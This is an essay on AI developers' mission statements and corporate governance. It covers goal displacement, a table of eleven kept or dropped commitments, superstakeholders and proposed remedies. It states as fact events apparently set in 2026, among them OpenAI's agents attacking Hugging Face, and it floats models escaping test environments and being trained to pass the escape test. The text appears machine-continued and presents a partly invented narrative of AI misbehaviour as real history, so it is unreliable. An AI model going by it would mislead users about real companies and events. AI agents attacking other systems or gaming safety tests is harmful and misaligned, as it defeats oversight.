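Sociologists call it *goal displacement* when an organisation neglects its declared goal in favour of its own survival or growth. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked it to goals that nobody can see or measure. People who can't tell whether they are getting closer to a goal tend to work towards things they can count. OpenAI can count its users and revenue, but it has no comparable figure for the benefit to humanity.

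The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made a related point about companies in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), writing that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is "answerable to neither". He can justify raising prices as a service to shareholders and lowering them as a service to the community. A mission to benefit humanity makes this problem worse, because humanity includes people with opposing interests. The same AI system might help a patient and put an illustrator out of work.

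Easterbrook and Fischel wanted managers to answer only to shareholders. Kovvali and Strine (2023), in *The Win-Win That Wasn't*, reply that this has not served society, because investors can also profit by shifting income and political power to themselves. Both arguments may be right. Managers who must answer to two groups can avoid answering to either, but if they answer only to shareholders, nobody represents the public.

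The journalist Karen Hao applies the criticism to OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025). She thinks the mission may have begun as sincere idealism but has become a formula for building power. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* quotes the central passage, where Hao writes that the mission "remains so vague that it can be interpreted and reinterpreted" and compares this to Napoleon's treatment of the French Revolution's motto.

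Hao supports the claim with a list of what the mission has meant since 2015. The list includes the move from open research to capped profits, Altman's description of paid access to GPT-3 as a "strategy for openness and benefit sharing", and his 2024 statement that a key part of the mission was to give people capable AI tools free or at a good price.

Hao's list is good evidence that the mission excludes few strategies, since OpenAI defended every strategy on it by citing the same purpose. It is weaker evidence of self-interest, because a company that had honestly changed its mind several times would produce a similar list. Tom Johnson, the technical writer who wrote the review, suspects that Hao began arranging details to strengthen her argument, and points out that many people besides Altman keep reinterpreting AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*,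 Hao herself says it is really hard to tell whether Altman believes in AGI or has found such beliefs politically useful. The capture argument holds either way, because a sincere believer whom nobody can correct is as free to misread the mission as a cynic.

### Which commitments lasted

If vagueness is what lets companies drift, their more exact promises should have lasted better. The table lists eleven commitments from the four companies.

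| Commitment | How exact | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: research without "a need to generate financial return" | Fairly exact | OpenAI's board | OpenAI took on investors in 2019 |
| OpenAI, 2016: no plans to develop commercial products | Fairly exact | OpenAI's board | OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 in 2020 |
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | A rough trigger, but no judge | OpenAI's board | OpenAI never applied it and left it out of its 2026 principles |
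| Google, 2018: no AI weapons | Fairly exact | Google | Google dropped it in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Fairly exact | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |
| xAI, 2023: an outside assessment of its public benefit every year | Exact | xAI's owners | xAI published no report and gave up the legal status in 2024 |
| Anthropic: no use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Fairly exact | Anthropic | Anthropic kept it, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk |
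| OpenAI, 2019: no licence to AGI for Microsoft | As exact as the term AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | They extended the licence to AGI in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2019: first-round investors earn at most 100 times their money | Exact | OpenAI and its investors; two attorneys general reviewed the change | OpenAI dropped it in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2019: a nonprofit controls the company | Exact | OpenAI's board; two attorneys general reviewed the plan | OpenAI planned to end it in 2024 but kept it |
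| OpenAI, 2025: a safety committee can halt releases | Exact about the power, vague about when to use it | OpenAI, but only with California's consent | Still in force; the committee has formally requested two delays |

A company can abandon even an exact promise, as OpenAI did when it dropped its numerical profit cap. The mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter has remained there since 2018, but that doesn't make it a stronger commitment, because a company has little reason to remove wording that never constrains it.

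Changes to a mission are easier to notice when its wording is exact. Anthropic couldn't drop its pause pledge without publishing a new policy, which reporters compared with the old one. When a company reads its mission differently, there is no new text to compare. Even an exact promise has to be public for outsiders to notice a change. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the size of OpenAI's profit cap was "not transparent", so outsiders couldn't tell how tightly it limited most investors.

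The third column explains more than the second. The companies could change seven of these commitments on their own authority, and six of those have gone or fallen into disuse. Changing Microsoft's licence also required Microsoft's signature, but Microsoft gained from the change. Officials with no financial stake had some say over the remaining three. Two of these survive, and the officials allowed the third, the profit cap, to be removed as part of a deal that gave the nonprofit a larger ordinary stake.

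The eleven cases suggest that the power to amend a promise matters more than its wording, and that requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person has nothing to gain. But eleven cases are too few to prove this, and all of them are disputed commitments, so promises that a company kept without dispute are missing. OpenAI's safety committee has had its present legal footing only since October 2025, while most of the other promises lasted longer than a year.

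### Whose interests

The capture argument assumes that the people who interpret the mission gain from some readings of it. Economists usually attribute the pressure to favor those readings to shareholders. In 2017, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how this pressure produces what they called *amoral drift*, in which companies gradually give up their social commitments even if their shareholders care about them. Hart later signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring.

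Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting a river. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling to him. She would pay $50,000 to save the river, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her shares will decide the outcome, so the expected value to her of not selling is about five cents. She sells, and so does everyone else. Directors who expect this will pollute the river themselves to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

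OpenAI and Anthropic have largely blocked capture by shareholders by limiting what shareholders can decide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they were "solving for the wrong variable" because the greater threat comes from *superstakeholders*, people and companies that a developer can't do without and that also hold a stake in its future profits. They include researchers with shares and technology companies that both invest in a developer and supply its computing power. They don't need votes, since they can threaten to leave or to stop supplying computing power.

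Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 fits this account well. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on the board, yet together they reversed its decision to fire him. Anthropic might be exposed in the same way, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares alongside its listing and also sell computing power or chips to AI developers.

The evidence doesn't fully support the chapter's prediction that both companies will keep drifting towards profit. People who own shares don't always put their financial interests first. Sutskever owned a large stake in OpenAI when he helped dismiss Altman, and many of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 received part of their pay in stock. Employees who are hard to replace can push a company towards caution as well as towards profit, depending on what they want.

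### Other explanations for the drift

Even directors with nothing to gain might have made many of the same choices, because their companies had to pay for computing and keep up with rivals. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures that Lévesque cites. If a company with that much revenue still can't cover its costs, a small charity could hardly have kept developing frontier AI on donations.

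The sociologist Tibor Dessewffy makes a similar allowance for OpenAI in *Too early to tell*, his review of Hao's book. He reads her account as showing that most of the company's steps were rational in their context and that the people who took them were not "cynical traitors". But he also takes from the book that OpenAI's need for enormous computing power began as a choice about how to pursue AGI and only later came to seem unavoidable. A board that makes such a choice can therefore create the pressure it later cites to justify its decisions.

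One way to separate competition from self-interest is to look for changes that competition didn't require. OpenAI dropped the profit cap even for its first investors, though it had received their money in 2019 and didn't need to offer a higher return to get it. OpenAI could argue that new investors wanted one simple class of shares and that it couldn't convert the old stakes without offering something in return. That explains part of the change, but not necessarily how much OpenAI gave the early investors.

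xAI is a clearer case. The annual report that it apparently never published would have cost very little and given nothing important to its rivals. Google had less need of investors than any of the others, so the cost of computing doesn't explain why it dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance. Competition might, and Hassabis cited a global contest for AI leadership.

The companies also claim to have learned from experience. If they learned honestly, some of their changes should go against their interests. The companies have dropped or stopped using eight of the commitments in the table, and each time the company involved gained more freedom. If each change had been equally likely to tighten or loosen a commitment, the chance of all eight being loosened would be 1 in 256.

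That number overstates the case against the companies. Several of OpenAI's changes followed from one decision to raise capital, so they aren't independent. A promise to develop no commercial products can hardly become stricter. The table also omits most of what the companies have added, such as OpenAI's policy of disclosing incidents and the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic. Since the summer of 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face made caution look more sensible to almost everyone, the companies' lessons have led them to tighten commitments as well as loosen them.

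A company's interpretation of its mission can also change because its staff changes, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 people, half are cautious and half are eager to move fast. If 20% of the cautious group resign in frustration each year, but only 5% of the others leave, then after four years about a third of the original staff who remain will be cautious.

OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders and later Sutskever and Murati, who started their own companies. Google DeepMind lost staff over a Pentagon contract. The people who stay are more likely to agree with the current strategy, and some of them will be the next to interpret the mission. A more exact mission might slow this change in who interprets it by giving cautious staff a text to appeal to, but it won't keep them from leaving.

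Competition probably explains the general direction of these changes better than private greed does. It explains less well why the companies gave up safeguards that were easy to keep, such as xAI's report or Google's promise about surveillance that violates international norms. Those decisions look more like the result of nobody being able to stop the people who made them.

### The case for leaving a mission vague

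The founders of these companies could not have written good detailed instructions for technology that nobody had built. The organisation theorists Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck made a similar point in *Camping on Seesaws* (1976). They argued that an organisation lasts longest when the people who do the work take the lead in learning and in inventing new methods, because outside designers' forecasts are unreliable. Commander's intent rests on similar reasoning. OpenAI needed the freedom to change its methods when Sutskever discovered that he had underestimated how much computing mattered.

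The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg gave another reason in 1984, when he argued that leaders often benefit from what he called *strategic ambiguity*, because people who disagree about details can still work together toward a broad goal. A researcher who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and a colleague who hopes it will cure cancer can both join a company that wants powerful AI to arrive safely. If its mission specified how much danger to accept, one of them would probably have to leave. The drawback is that people may discover how much they disagree only in a crisis, as OpenAI's directors and staff did when both appealed to the mission in November 2023.

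Exact goals can also do harm. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) accepts that specific, challenging goals motivate people far better than vague instructions to do their best, but argues that these same qualities often cause harm. For example, if a developer promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, its managers could meet the target by relabelling other projects as safety research.

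This objection to precise missions applies more to targets than to limits. People given a target may neglect everything else, but a promise not to build weapons leaves them free to pursue any other goal. A developer could therefore keep a broad mission and attach a few exact limits to it. The defence of vagueness is a good argument for keeping the mission broad, but not for letting the people in charge remove the limits whenever they want.

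The costly decisions of 2026 are the best evidence against the capture argument. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed its next model. OpenAI twice paused training and withheld a model it had planned to sell. If developers always interpreted vague missions in favour of profit, we would not expect these decisions.

Some of these decisions also served the companies' commercial interests, and they didn't last long. Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* recalls that Anthropic warned that frontier development might need to slow down and shortly afterwards released its most powerful model yet. In each case, the company's own managers or directors made the decision. Their caution shows that people can interpret a vague mission against their immediate interests. It doesn't show that anyone could have forced them to,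 and the same wording would have let less careful managers carry on.

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* is the fullest attempt to test whether legal structure affects conduct. The AI Now Institute published it on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque examines how Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are each organised, compares that with what each has done, and then looks for ways to enforce their missions.

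The method compares three companies with different legal forms, and compares OpenAI before and after each of its two changes of form. If structure had a strong effect, the companies should behave differently from one another, and OpenAI should have behaved differently after each change. Lévesque finds instead that the companies converge on for-profit goals despite their different structures.

Lévesque makes this claim in a cautious form and a bold one. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the summary AI Now published two weeks earlier, she writes that structure "alone does not force" the companies to live up to their missions. The cases support this. OpenAI's board, for example, had complete legal control in 2023 and still couldn't uphold its decision. Her bolder claim, that the companies eventually resolve every tension in favour of financial interest, is too strong. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's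 terms is an exception, and the delays OpenAI's safety committee requested very probably are too.

Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal form. OpenAI changed its form while the technology was improving quickly and investors were becoming much more interested in it, so any of these could have caused a change in its behaviour. Including xAI would have helped a little, since it gave up a special legal form altogether.

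The companies also influence one another, which makes them harder to compare. If Anthropic's structure led it to adopt a careful practice, and OpenAI and Google copied it to avoid losing recruits, the three companies would behave alike. A researcher might then conclude that structure makes no difference, although Anthropic's structure had improved all three. Conversely, an ordinary company's haste could force the others to hurry.

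The AI Now Institute says it aims to redirect AI away from its current course, including the "consolidation of power in very few companies". It accepts no corporate funding, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it is likely to be critical of the companies. Lévesque's conclusion about listed companies is more balanced than that might suggest. She expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but she also expects them to create openings for shareholder activists and for people who can use the stricter disclosure rules of securities law.

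### Remedies

A mission's breadth is the easiest problem to fix on paper. A company can list things it will never do, as Google did in 2018, or define a trigger that requires it to act. A good trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a named judge and a consequence. OpenAI's promise to stop competing had a rough threshold and a vague consequence, but no measurement or named judge.

A better rule might require the company to stop training a model within 48 hours if two of three named outside laboratories find that it escapes from its test environment in more than 5% of attempts. Training could resume once the laboratories had measured a rate below 1%. Directors could not avoid the rule by arguing about what benefits humanity. But they might train the model to pass that one test, or the real danger might be something nobody had thought to measure. And if the directors could repeal the rule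 at their next meeting, it would last only as long as they wanted.

Separate interpreters are meant to keep the people who carry out the mission from also deciding what it requires. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of a legal paper, argues that these interpreters can do too much, although critics usually worry that they will do too little.

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors tried to end sales by the company's Israeli partner by announcing, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew its licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the partner what it needed to keep selling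 the ice cream permanently.

The paper counts OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second failure of this kind, since the directors lost their seats and OpenAI may have become less safe. It argues that Anthropic's design is less risky because it has a "kill switch": a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust and remove its directors. If the founders' majority of the vote counts here too, investors couldn't use the switch without them.

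Two failures are not enough to condemn the idea. At OpenAI, the directors' secrecy and haste probably did as much damage as their independence. A kill switch protects investors from reckless guardians, but it also makes careful guardians more timid, because they know they can lose their positions by defending the mission too firmly.

Ebrahim offers a more encouraging example in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, a newspaper that became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. He thinks this structure lets it attract investment without compromising its journalism. But a newspaper doesn't need hundreds of billions of dollars, and its owner can judge the product by reading it. An AI developer's guardians need staff who can inspect its systems for them. Those staff must not depend on the managers, because a company can disband any team it employs to interpret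 its mission. Ebrahim cites a report by the technology outlet Platformer that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

None of these measures changes what the people in charge stand to gain. A profit cap does, as does the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth, but neither affects ambition.

A rule requiring notice before an amendment is easy to follow and leaves the company free to change its mind. OpenAI must already give California's attorney general such notice. If Google had been required to give the public 90 days' notice before removing its list, its staff would have had time to object and its managers would have had to defend each deletion. But a notice rule covers only rewording, not reinterpretation or redefinition. A broader rule would require the company to announce and explain any important change in how it applies the mission, but managers would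 have to decide which changes were important.

Outside enforcement addresses the claim that nobody can overrule the companies, though that claim is already too simple. Social Europe reports that the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's models in 2026 over alleged security concerns. But the government was acting on its own view of security, and another administration might not have intervened.

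A more predictable version would borrow from accounting. After a series of corporate frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed US companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and required many of these companies to have an independent auditor check the result. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes the same for critical AI safety controls. Managers might have to certify, for instance, that an agent under test can't reach the internet. An auditor would then try to prove them wrong, and investors would learn of any serious weakness. Such an audit might have found the faults that let OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.

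An auditor can check whether a control works without deciding what benefits humanity, so a vague mission wouldn't matter. For the same reason, an audit can't show whether the company should be building the system at all. Auditors also need to be independent of the people they check. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture plan to put $1 billion each into expanding independent AI assessment. The field badly needs that capacity, but assessors who rely on a developer's money may hesitate to fail its models.

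Others want officials to approve models before release. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Business Times, cites Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected US senator who favours an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Most consumer goods go on sale without prior approval, so the article is wrong to claim that no other industry lets companies judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. But medicines and aircraft do need approval, and an AI system that can attack other companies on its own has more in common with them than with most consumer goods.

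A stated mission could even delay such laws. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, warns that if people believe corporate leaders will protect them voluntarily, they may stop pressing for reforms that would actually protect them. AI developers have rarely cited their missions as a reason to avoid regulation lately. Amodei has asked for officials who could stop his own training runs, and Altman wants limits on the whole industry.

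Laws are harder for an AI developer to change than its own policies, but it can still try to choose the people who write them. The Business Times reports that Musk spent almost half a billion dollars on Republican candidates' campaigns in 2026.
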